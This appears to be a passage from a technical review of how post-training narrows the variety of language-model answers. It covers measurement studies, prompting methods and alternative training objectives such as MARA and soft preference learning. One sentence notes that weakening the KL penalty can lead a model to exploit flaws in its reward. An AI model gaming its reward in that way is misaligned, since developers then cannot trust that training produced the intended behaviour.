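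The study compares a group of people with one model, and a single person asked eight times would probably name the same car each time. A group is still the right standard for a model that advises millions of people. However, the study included no base models, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from post-training.

### Sameness within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured repetition within each model separately from similarity between models, because users could still find variety by switching if each model repeated itself but differed from the others. They drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average embedding similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Average similarity between models ranged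 from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different developers, used several of the same phrases to describe a set of iPhone cases.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues cited a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions, but any two relevant answers to the same question would be more alike than that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models. Pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The fairer comparison still shows some convergence, but much less than the raw numbers suggest.

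The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers from 25 models seemed to form two groups, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. In the data from 43 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90% of answers and weaving in 3%, with the rest scattered over many rarer images. They rightly reject the claim that there are two groups, but one idea in 90% of answers is a clearer case of strategy collapse than two groups would have been.

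Time also drew some of the least varied answers when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors on twelve topics. The most common idea for each topic made up, on average, 48% of the answers they could classify. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models might be no narrower than people on this topic. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to check, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

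More recent measurements suggest that a model's own answers are becoming more alike, while the trend in similarity between models depends on the measure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* compares 15 open models, one per year from each of five families in 2024, 2025 and 2026, on 25 measures of content and form. Differences among a model's own answers shrank on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while differences between models grew on 14 of 21.

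The distance between models' whole-answer embeddings fell by 10%, consistent with Patel and colleagues (2026), who also used embeddings and reported growing convergence. But when the researchers matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%. The sentence-level measure also correlated better with human judgements of meaning (0.61, against 0.42 for the embeddings). The difference between models in their use of lists fell by 40%, so a user who puts the same question to several assistants may increasingly get a list from each, though with different points in it. Model size and architecture also changed between releases, so post-training may not have caused any of these trends.

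### Elias and the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to trace a repeated pattern in model-written stories back to training data. They collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, using five versions of a bare request for a story. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51%, and a character called Elias in 26%. The title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret" appeared on 56% of Claude's stories.

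The names recur in other languages too. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. Leo is popular with French parents, but it accounted for 16.6% of characters in the French stories and only 0.7% of births. On average, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name.

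Ordinary fiction does not explain the pattern, since Elias appears 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories but 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels. Hamilton and Mimno searched Olmo 3's public training data and found that the name was rare in the pretraining data but appeared 52.7 times per million words in the post-training stories. Only about 3,000 of those 78,958 stories, or 4%, contained any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3% in the SFT data to 8% in the DPO data and 11% in the reinforcement learning data.

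The pattern appeared in only 4% of the training stories but dominated the output. Comparing the two may overstate how strongly training amplified it, because many of the training stories were fan fiction or answers to other specific requests, in which a lighthouse keeper would be out of place. A fairer comparison would use only training stories that answer a bare request, where the share could be much higher. For the preference pairs, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen stories. DPO also uses the rejected ones, so we can't tell from the 8% whether it pushed the model towards lighthouses.

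Mozo Quesada and colleagues overstate Hamilton and Mimno's work when they describe it as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno matched words and did not retrain a model without the suspect stories. They also speculate, without testing it, that alignment teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and so to prefer the safest stories that remain. If they are right, caution would be a cause of the narrowing in fiction. Retraining without the 3,000 stories would show whether those stories matter, and retraining without the adult stories instead would test the role of caution.

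### People who write with a model

A narrow model might matter little if people edited its suggestions heavily or used them only for phrasing. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) tested this with 38 experienced writers and ten opinion topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with suggestions from the base model davinci and one with suggestions from text-davinci-003. The order and topics were randomised, and each condition produced 100 essays.

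The writers used the two models about equally. They accepted roughly 70% of the suggestions they requested, and with either model, about a third of the final text came from the model. To compare the arguments, Padmakumar and He had another model summarise each essay as a list of key points. The average overlap between essays on the same topic was 0.154 for writers working alone, 0.158 with davinci and 0.166 with text-davinci-003. Only the increase with text-davinci-003 was statistically significant. When the researchers grouped similar key points, 94% were unique among the solo essays, 93% with davinci and 88% with text-davinci-003.

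The effect is small, but it appears in people's arguments as well as their wording. It came mainly from text the model supplied, since the writers' own sentences were about equally varied in every condition. That is reassuring about a single session, but people who use an assistant every day might gradually adopt its arguments.

The design controls for the topics, the software and, by randomisation, the writers. It does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because text-davinci-003 had also learned to follow instructions. Commenters on the 2023 reply to Janus identified text-davinci-003's direct starting point as code-davinci-002, a later base model than davinci, so the two assistants also differed in pretraining.

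In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) report that an assistant's idea can help a writer while making the writer's story more like other people's. Preference data misses a similar loss, because a rater comparing two answers to the bakery question can say which is more helpful but cannot see that thousands of other people have already received the same list.

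## Whether other answers are lost or only suppressed

An assistant that almost always gives the balanced list may have lost the ability to recommend or reframe, or it may still do both under a different prompt. To find out which, researchers have changed the prompt or the way software selects tokens, without retraining the model for variety. Their results look contradictory unless one distinguishes three things a model can lose. The default mix is how often it gives each kind of answer when the prompt asks for none in particular. The ability to sample is how closely its answers across many separate requests match the proportions the prompt calls for. Steerability is its ability to take a particular perspective when told to.

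### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who blame typicality bias for much of the narrowing, argue that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to each request. If asked for one joke about coffee, it gives the most typical joke, but if asked for five, it gives a typical list of five, which contains different jokes. Verbalized sampling asks for several answers together with their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues expect the typical response to that request to resemble the mix of answers in the pretraining data.

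For the bakery question, the prompt could be:

"Should I leave my job to open a bakery? Write five possible answers, picked at random from everything you might say, and state how probable each one is."

The model writes all five in one reply. It might give the balanced list a probability of 0.40, advice to open the bakery 0.25, advice to stay 0.15, a suggestion to try a weekend market stall first 0.12, and the reframing 0.08. The user can read all five, or software can draw one at random and show only that one. The user can also ask for answers with probabilities below a threshold such as 0.10. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower thresholds produced more variety.

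Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers to each of 100 prompts per task, five to a reply, and measured the average embedding distance between them as a percentage. These are the averages across models:

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

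Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct prompting. Quality scores from a judge model, which ranged from 59 to 84 with direct prompting, fell by one to three points. Diversity increased more in the bigger models.

Asking for a plain list of answers, without probabilities, achieved between 59% and 89% of the gain, so most of it came from asking for several answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from adding probabilities. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with a plain list and 87.2% with probabilities, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%. The probabilities may matter more for stories. When people rated how much pairs of stories differed on a four-point scale, direct prompting scored 2.74, the plain list 2.76, and verbalized sampling 3.06.

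The diversity score also overstates how varied this method's answers are. If a model wrote the same five jokes in all six replies, it would still score high, because 83% of the pairs among its 30 jokes would be pairs of different jokes.

The strongest evidence that answers survive training comes from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. On poems, the base model's diversity score was 45.4. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO, or 23.8% of the base model's. With verbalized sampling, the score after DPO was 66.8% of the base model's. Both prompts used the same trained model, so at least part of the diversity missing under direct prompting was still available. The score is based on embedding distance, so it cannot show whether the new poems are ones the base model would have written. Some of the diversity still missing may also have come from bad poems that training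 was supposed to remove.

Verbalized sampling did not make models noticeably less cautious. On average, they refused 98.2% of 353 harmful requests with direct prompting and 97.5% with verbalized sampling. The refusals varied in wording and in the reasons given.

### Naming a US state

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the stated probabilities resemble the pretraining data. When asked to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet said California 95% of the time and Texas nearly all the rest. They then asked it for every possible answer with its probability and averaged ten attempts. They compared these averages with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents.

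The KL divergence between the stated probabilities and the web counts was 0.12, compared with 16.16 for the direct answers. An even spread over all 50 states would give 0.44, so the stated probabilities reflected some of the real differences between states. GPT-4.1 gave almost the same results.

The web counts are only a rough guide to what a base model would answer. They include mentions of New York City and George Washington, and Zhang and colleagues did not ask a base model the question. The test also used probabilities that the models wrote down rather than states they chose one at a time.

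### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o a distribution, asked for a single answer drawn from it, and repeated the request 200 times. When the prompt called for an even choice among the numbers 1 to 5, the model gave the same number in 94.3% of calls. When the prompt called for A with 70% probability and B with 30%, the model always gave A, and it always gave B when the percentages were swapped.

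The failure is less extreme on some other prompts and models. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 in all 200, and the newer GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in only 11%. GPT-4o also chose heads in 85% of coin flips. When asked to choose a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in 46% of calls.

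GPT-4o matched target distributions much more closely when it could describe the whole distribution in one reply, either as a list of 20 draws or as a set of probabilities. Jang and colleagues measured the error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. Both kinds of description had an average error of 0.03 across five targets. Eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time had errors of 0.43 to 0.52, even though some explained the problem or gave examples.

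One of those eight prompts told the model to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. For the 70–30 target, any number below 0.70 meant A. The model's numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it followed the procedure correctly and still chose A every time.

The low error for descriptions is weak evidence of knowledge, because the model could largely copy the proportions from the prompt. A test on 100 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys is more informative. When GPT-4o estimated how Americans had answered each question, its average error was 0.22. When it answered once as each of 100 imagined respondents, the error was 0.46. The model therefore knew more about the range of opinion than its individual answers showed, but it may still be unable to argue well for a view that it knows 30% of people hold.

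Post-training appears to worsen the failure. In three model families, the error on the five targets was about 0.20 for the base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for the instruction-tuned ones. One family, Mistral, had no RLHF stage. In OLMo 2, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. The base models received their prompts in a different format, which could have affected these comparisons. To rule this out, Jang and colleagues kept the format fixed and applied varying fractions of the weight changes from post-training. The error generally grew with the fraction.

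Their results also show how verbalized sampling can produce variety without random choice inside the model. GPT-4o's lists of 20 draws had nearly the same order each time, so the model was composing a suitable list rather than making 20 separate choices. With a list of only one draw, the failure returned in full. Likewise, a model might offer nearly the same five answers to the bakery question each time. Software could then give different users different answers from that set, but asking the model again would produce few new ones.

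Rewording the question also brings out other answers. When Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the respondent's description, the survey error fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing the spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. On open-ended questions, such as which problem facing the country matters most, paraphrasing raised entropy by an average of 0.98 in four smaller models, or about 2.7 times as many effective answers. Users word the same question in different ways, so tests that repeat one prompt probably overstate how similar the answers are across users.

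### Temperature and other decoding changes

Raising the temperature can make a repetitive model's answers more varied. Software divides the model's token scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more likely without changing which token is most likely. Suppose a collapsed model gives the bakery list with probability 0.97, the recommendation with 0.02 and the reframing with 0.01. If temperature acted on whole strategies, a setting of 2 would change these to 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. In practice it acts on every token, so the wording also becomes more random and can eventually stop making sense.

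The available temperature settings are too low to correct a severely collapsed model. In GPT-4o's 70–30 choice, the scores of the two answers differed by 14.75. Matching the target would take a temperature of about 17, but the developer's interface allows at most 2. On 13 of the survey questions, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 reduced the error only from 0.479 to 0.463. Jang and colleagues found that varying top-p, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p, made even less difference.

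Temperature works better on poems, which involve many more choices. But when Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, verbalized sampling balanced diversity and quality better than direct prompting did. Combining it with a higher temperature improved the balance further.

Other methods change the model's computation before it answers. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3 models that reasoned in a language picked at random for each answer from about 100. As more answers were sampled, variety levelled off much more slowly than when the models always reasoned in the same language. In Olmo 3, by contrast, removing the visible reasoning barely changed the variety of answers about values. The method in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* weakens self-reinforcing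 patterns in a model's internal state as it writes. This reduces looping and blandness within a long text, which is a different problem from giving many users the same answer.

### Training toward one side of a value

The prompts described so far asked for variety in general. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether a model can still take a specific perspective after training has favoured the opposite one. It used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers each. The dilemmas cover six cultural-value dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism, and comfort with uncertainty versus a preference for structure. One dilemma asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

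For each dimension, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model toward each side, making twelve runs per model and method. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. They held out 1,536 questions for testing, including all those about work or family.

The default test asked each question neutrally. The steering test described one side's principle and told the model to answer accordingly. The recognition test described the same principle but asked only which answer matched it. A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the model succeeded for both sides. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 with SFT:

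| Stage | Chose the trained side by default | Could follow both sides | Recognised both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After recognition training | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The default starts at 50% because the twelve runs train toward both sides of each dimension. The model lost just as much steerability on the work and family questions, so it had not simply memorised answers to particular topics.

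DPO and RLHF had similar effects. With DPO, the default collapsed at every penalty strength β, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. With RLHF, the trained side's share of default answers rose from 52% at β = 0.2 to 90% at β = 0.02. Steerability declined throughout training, and faster under weaker penalties.

Training also amplified the majority preference in the RLHF runs. When 75% of the preferences favoured the trained side, the model chose that side by default on 93% of questions at β = 0.001, about the same as with unanimous preferences. When 55% favoured it, the model chose it by default on 70% of questions.

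Dierking and colleagues calculated the RLHF updates exactly over the two answers instead of sampling, so sampling noise cannot explain these results. However, the test compares only the two answer letters, and the trained models put, on average, less than half of their probability on those letters. The SFT result is more secure because in six of the twelve runs, the letters kept at least 80% of the probability and steerability was still no higher than 0.9%.

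### Can't or won't

A model that fails to take the other side may not recognize which answer fits that side, or it may recognize the answer and still not give it. Dierking and colleagues found that in most steering failures, the model also failed to recognize the matching answer. They then trained the collapsed Llama models only to identify which answer matched a described principle. Steerability recovered after a small number of updates, while the models' default answers mostly stayed the same.

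This suggests that the two abilities are closely linked, but the evidence that losing recognition causes a model to lose steerability is weaker. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so training on one task may directly teach the other. Before training, Llama could also follow both sides on more questions than it could recognise, so a model can sometimes comply without passing the recognition test.

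Their own replication with political survey questions fits the explanation poorly. One-sided SFT lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised both to about 65%, so it can improve steerability even when lost recognition did not cause the drop.

The loss was also much smaller when the SFT-trained Llama models answered in their own words. A judge model rated how well each answer followed the instruction on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. When the models were told to take the side that training opposed, their average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. They almost never chose that side in the multiple-choice test but could usually still argue for it. The free-text results for RLHF did not show that weaker penalties did more damage. Scores fell during training at every penalty strength, and the models trained with the strongest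 penalties were among the least steerable.

### What each experiment measures

Verbalized sampling widens the mix of answers that users receive by default. Because it does not require the model to choose at random, it can work on models that fail when asked for one random answer at a time. Jang and colleagues ask the model for probabilities, which is essentially the same method, and the two had nearly identical errors on the survey questions.

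Calling a model repeatedly with a stated target distribution tests whether it can sample, and a model can fail that test without having lost any of the answers. GPT-4o gave A or B depending on which one the prompt made more likely, so both answers were still available even though it could not mix them.

Dierking and colleagues measured the model's default answers with neutral prompts and its steerability with explicit instructions. The difference between the two was clearest in their DPO run at β = 2, where the default answers collapsed but the model could still follow instructions to take either side on most questions.

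These results suggest that, in ordinary assistants, much of the missing variety is suppressed rather than erased. The Countdown experiment by Zhou and Li supports this, since the model completed neglected kinds of solution much more often when it was given the beginning of one. The severe loss of steerability comes from training that favoured one side on every or nearly every question, which is harsher than normal post-training.

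The evidence on normal post-training is mixed. Sorensen and colleagues, as cited by Dierking and colleagues, found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across many tasks. But instruction training made Llama easier to steer on the risk questionnaire that Wang, Li and Chen used. A direct test would use open-ended advice to measure the default mix, sampling and steerability in the same model before and after RLHF.

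Even a fully steerable model may not help users who don't know what to ask for. Someone who has never wondered whether they want to run a business or just bake is unlikely to ask the model to raise that question, but might notice it if it appeared among five answers.

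## Trials of changed penalties and training targets

Developers can alter either the penalty or the reward used in training to vary the answers that users get without special prompts.

### Stronger penalties, entropy bonuses and early stopping

Raising β is the simplest change. Suppose the bakery list scores 0.1 and the other two strategies score 0, so the reference policy's average reward is 0.060. The optimal policy's average reward is 0.100 at β = 0.01 and 0.080 at β = 0.1. The stronger penalty raises the effective number of strategies from 1.0 to 1.8 but halves the reward that training adds.

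Trained models became more varied under stronger penalties in the RLHF runs by Dierking and colleagues, but not in the summarisation runs by Kirk and colleagues.

Developers do not always fix β in advance. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first RLHF work on language models set a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust the penalty:

new β = old β · (1 + 0.1 · e), where e = (KL − target) / target

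The controller keeps e between −0.2 and 0.2, so β changes by at most 2% per step. Runs with different random seeds then end at about the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare. The controller does not guarantee variety, though. A bakery policy that always gives the list has a divergence of 0.51, so any target above that allows complete collapse.

Research on reasoning often weakens or removes the penalty instead. *SAGE* (2026) reports that this can raise pass@k but often makes training unstable, leads the model to exploit flaws in the reward, or lowers pass@1. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to because the penalty has different effects in each setting. When all correct answers earn the same reward, a strong penalty mainly keeps the model close to a reference policy that often fails. In chat, it also limits the effect of small score gaps between acceptable answers.

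An entropy bonus adds α · H(π) to the objective, where H(π) is the policy's entropy. The KL penalty already contains such a bonus, by an identity that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

A penalty of strength β is therefore an entropy bonus of strength β plus an equally strong pull towards text that is likely under the reference policy. With only an entropy bonus of strength α, the optimal policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to e^(r(y)/α), so small score gaps still become large odds, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out. In the bakery example, α = 0.1 gives the list a probability of 58% and the other two answers 21% each, while α = 0.01 gives the list more than 99.9%. At α = 0.1 the average reward is 0.058, slightly below the reference policy's average before training.

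Early stopping limits how far the policy moves, whatever the target. Xiao and colleagues say it appears to be one of OpenAI's approaches to the bias towards majority preferences. But in the Countdown puzzles, stopping PPO when it found the most solutions would have given up most of its eventual gain in accuracy.

### Other divergences

An f-divergence replaces the logarithm in the KL penalty with a different measure of how far the policy has moved. It is the average of f(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the reference policy's responses, for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the standard KL divergence, and f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL. At the optimum, for every response to which the policy gives any probability,

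r(y) = β · f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ

where f′ is the slope of f and λ is the same for every response. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels λ and gives the loss for f-DPO, a method that Wang, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023):

−log σ(β [f′(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − f′(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

Answers with equal scores keep their starting proportions whenever f′ is strictly increasing, as they do under the standard and forward KL penalties. The choice of f changes only how steeply the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer rise with the gap in scores.

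A different divergence can still help during training. The standard penalty averages over the current policy's own answers, so a strategy that the policy has stopped producing hardly affects it. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead compute the penalty from answers sampled from the initial policy, so it still covers the model's earlier solutions. With the forward KL, this amounts to training the model to imitate those answers while also maximizing the reward. In experiments on mathematics and database queries, they report higher pass@1 and pass@k, with less forgetting of other tasks. The method also saves computation because the reference model does not have to run during training.

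*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found the opposite on mathematics. The standard KL worked better than the forward KL with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, probably because the forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. The size of the difference depended on the formula used to estimate the divergence from samples. GX-Chen and colleagues add that some GRPO implementations may have estimated the forward KL when they were meant to use the standard one. Reported differences between the two divergences may therefore be partly due to differences in code.

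*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) applies the forward KL to a target based on rewards. Sampling from the full target is impractical, so the method builds a smaller one from each group of sampled answers, giving more probability to those with higher rewards. If a group contains three lists and one reframing with equal rewards, the target probability for each answer is 0.25. The reframing is included only if it is sampled, so the method can preserve a strategy that the policy still uses but cannot restore one that has disappeared.

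### Contraction-Aware PPO

*Escaping Policy Contraction* treats reward, entropy and closeness to the reference policy as three separate goals. Its method, Contraction-Aware PPO (CaPPO), calculates a gradient for each goal and follows the shortest weighted average of the three. To take an example with only two goals, suppose reward rises fastest in the direction (2, 0) and entropy in the direction (−1, 1). Following the reward gradient alone would lower entropy. The shortest weighted average is (0.2, 0.6), and a small step in that direction raises both. A controller also steers the policy towards a chosen entropy per token.

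The experiments used three preference datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. CaPPO's win rate was 2 to 4 percentage points higher than ordinary PPO's, and the share of SFT answers that kept a non-negligible probability rose by 0.2 to 0.3. These gains are encouraging because quality and variety improved together in RLHF itself. However, neither that share nor the entropy per token shows how many response strategies users would see.

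### Matching the raters' proportions

Xiao and colleagues wanted a policy that reproduces the proportions implied by the reward model, π(y) = e^(r(y)) / Σ e^(r(y′)). If raters split 60–40 between two answers, the policy should give those answers in the same ratio. They wanted this only for questions without a single correct answer.

To find a regulariser R(π) that has this effect, they set the slope of the objective to zero at the desired policy. This gives a differential equation,

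π R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

whose solution is −log π, plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The objective is then the average of r(y) − log π(y), or reward plus an entropy bonus of strength exactly 1. With the list ahead by 0.1, the three bakery strategies would have probabilities of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32.

In practice, this objective produced unreadable text. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is, and very high values usually indicate unnatural text. The reference policy no longer has any influence, and meaningless texts vastly outnumber meaningful ones. If a meaningless text scores 10 points below a good answer, it is about 22,000 times less likely, but a million such texts are together still 45 times as likely as that answer.

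Xiao and colleagues therefore restored the KL penalty for text whose probability under the reference policy is below a threshold. This brought the policy closer to the raters' preferences but made its answers less varied, as measured by entropy. With Llama-2-7B and a threshold of 0.3, the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. Entropy was lower than under standard RLHF in all nine settings they tried with this model. Perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

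### Separating variety from the reference policy

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, split the KL penalty into its two parts and give each its own strength. Their method, soft preference learning, maximises

E[r(y)] + α · H(π) + β · Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

The optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · e^(r(y)/α). Setting α = β gives standard RLHF. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the preference matching that produced unreadable text, so keeping β above zero retains some pull towards natural language. The version without reinforcement learning changes the DPO loss to

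−log σ(α log[π(chosen)/π(rejected)] − β log[π_ref(chosen)/π_ref(rejected)])

This optimum is the standard one with every response's probability raised to the power β/α, so the ratio α/β acts as a temperature for whole responses. At β = 0.1, with the list's reward ahead by 0.1, the standard optimum for the bakery question is 80/15/5. Doubling α to 0.2 changes it to 60/26/15 and raises the effective number of strategies from 1.8 to 2.6. At β = 0.01, doubling α only reduces the odds of the list over the recommendation from 44,000:1 to 210:1.

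Applying temperature to whole responses never changes which response is most likely, but applying it token by token can. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the HH-RLHF preference data and asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising its token temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but also introduced non-words and fragments of code. Soft preference learning with α/β = 2 produced more varied names and relationships with much less damage to the text. Slocum and colleagues also report better accuracy on difficult mathematics problems when the model has several attempts.

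Quality still fell when α was too high, and the best results came from settings between α = β and α = 1. One reason may be noise in the data. Raters disagree on about 37% of judgements in HH-RLHF, and some of that disagreement is probably random error. Amplifying the majority view removes such errors along with real differences of opinion.

### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that the optimum gives every good answer the same probability. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds a short calculation to each training step:

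1. Sample a batch of answers from the current policy and score them.
2. Among the answers that score at least a threshold τ, choose the one that the reference policy finds most likely. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every answer y that reaches the threshold with r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].
4. Leave the other rewards unchanged and update the policy as usual.

Suppose the bakery list scores 0.80, the other two strategies score 0.70, and τ is 0.60. The list is the anchor.

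| Strategy | Starting probability | Original score | MARA score, β = 0.1 | MARA score, β = 0.01 | Standard optimum, β = 0.1 | MARA optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Recommendation | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Reframing | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.979 | 0.818 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

At β = 0.1, the reframing needs 0.279 added to its score to become as likely as the list. Of that, 0.100 closes the gap in scores and 0.179 makes up for its lower starting probability. At β = 0.01, it needs only 0.118.

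Standard training collapsed when Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random, but many MARA runs on the same task ended close to an even split. Stopping a standard run earlier would not have done as well, because across checkpoints from different points in training, MARA produced more varied outputs at the same level of correctness.

GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and tested it on creative questions. They scored the answers with a reward model they had not used in training, and counted how many different kinds of answer Qwen gave to each question.

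| Model | Training reward | Separate reward model | Distinct answers | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO, a method similar to GRPO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, standard KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA with the forward KL did better than RLOO on both quality and the number of distinct answers. The improvement with the standard KL could be due to chance, because each count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25. GRPO and RLOO had hardly reduced the number of distinct answers, so there was little collapse to correct.

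MARA evens out the probabilities of individual responses, so a strategy with more good wordings gets more total probability. If the list has 1,000 good wordings and the reframing has 10, the list gets 99%. Length causes a related problem. If each token has an average log probability of −1, a 200-token list totals −200 and a 20-token recommendation totals −20. At β = 0.1, MARA would raise the list's reward by 18 points more than the recommendation's. The choice between 1 and 2 avoids both problems because each answer has only one accepted form.

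MARA also makes all answers above the threshold equally likely, whether they are excellent or barely pass. If the reward model overrates a rare kind of bad answer, MARA makes that kind more likely too.

### Inverse probability scaling

To counter the rich-get-richer effect, Sinha and colleagues rescale the rewards in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*:

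adjusted reward = r(o) / max(p̂(o), ε)

Here p̂(o) is the outcome's share of the current group of samples, and ε keeps the reward for a rare outcome from becoming too large. If a group contains ten lists, five recommendations and one reframing, each earning 1, then without ε each list gets 1.6, each recommendation 3.2 and the reframing 16. Each strategy earns 16 in total, which removes the advantage of being common. In the softmax model, the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

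Sinha and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-3 4B Instruct on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles for which a program can list every valid answer. The trained model found 44% of valid causal graphs, compared with 16% after ordinary GRPO. It found 90% of valid block structures, up from 32%, and 61% of valid logical expressions, up from 9.5%. These are large gains in variety, but the percentages do not show how many invalid answers the model also gave.

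In a drug-design task called ALL-AMIDE, the scaled method found 1,478 molecules above a reward threshold, while the established method REINVENT found one. GX-Chen and colleagues report that REINVENT found more than 5,400 on a task with the same name and threshold. The two set-ups must have differed considerably, and the baseline of one molecule is probably too weak to be informative.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. With ε = 0.2, the recovery rate on causal graphs was 18% with groups of 4, 44% with groups of 16, 26% with groups of 32 and 42% with groups of 64. Sinha and colleagues say the method does not apply directly to PPO, which relies on a learned value estimate.

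Using it for RLHF raises two further problems. Almost every chat answer is worded differently, so developers would need a classifier to decide which answers count as the same outcome. Reward model scores also have no natural zero, and adding ten points to every score would make probabilities proportional to reward almost equal for good and bad answers.

### Choosing the mix of perspectives

Dierking and colleagues let developers set the mix of perspectives directly. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that express each perspective, and q the target shares. With β as the strength of the KL penalty and κ as the strength of the new one, the objective is

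E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − κ · KL(p ‖ q)

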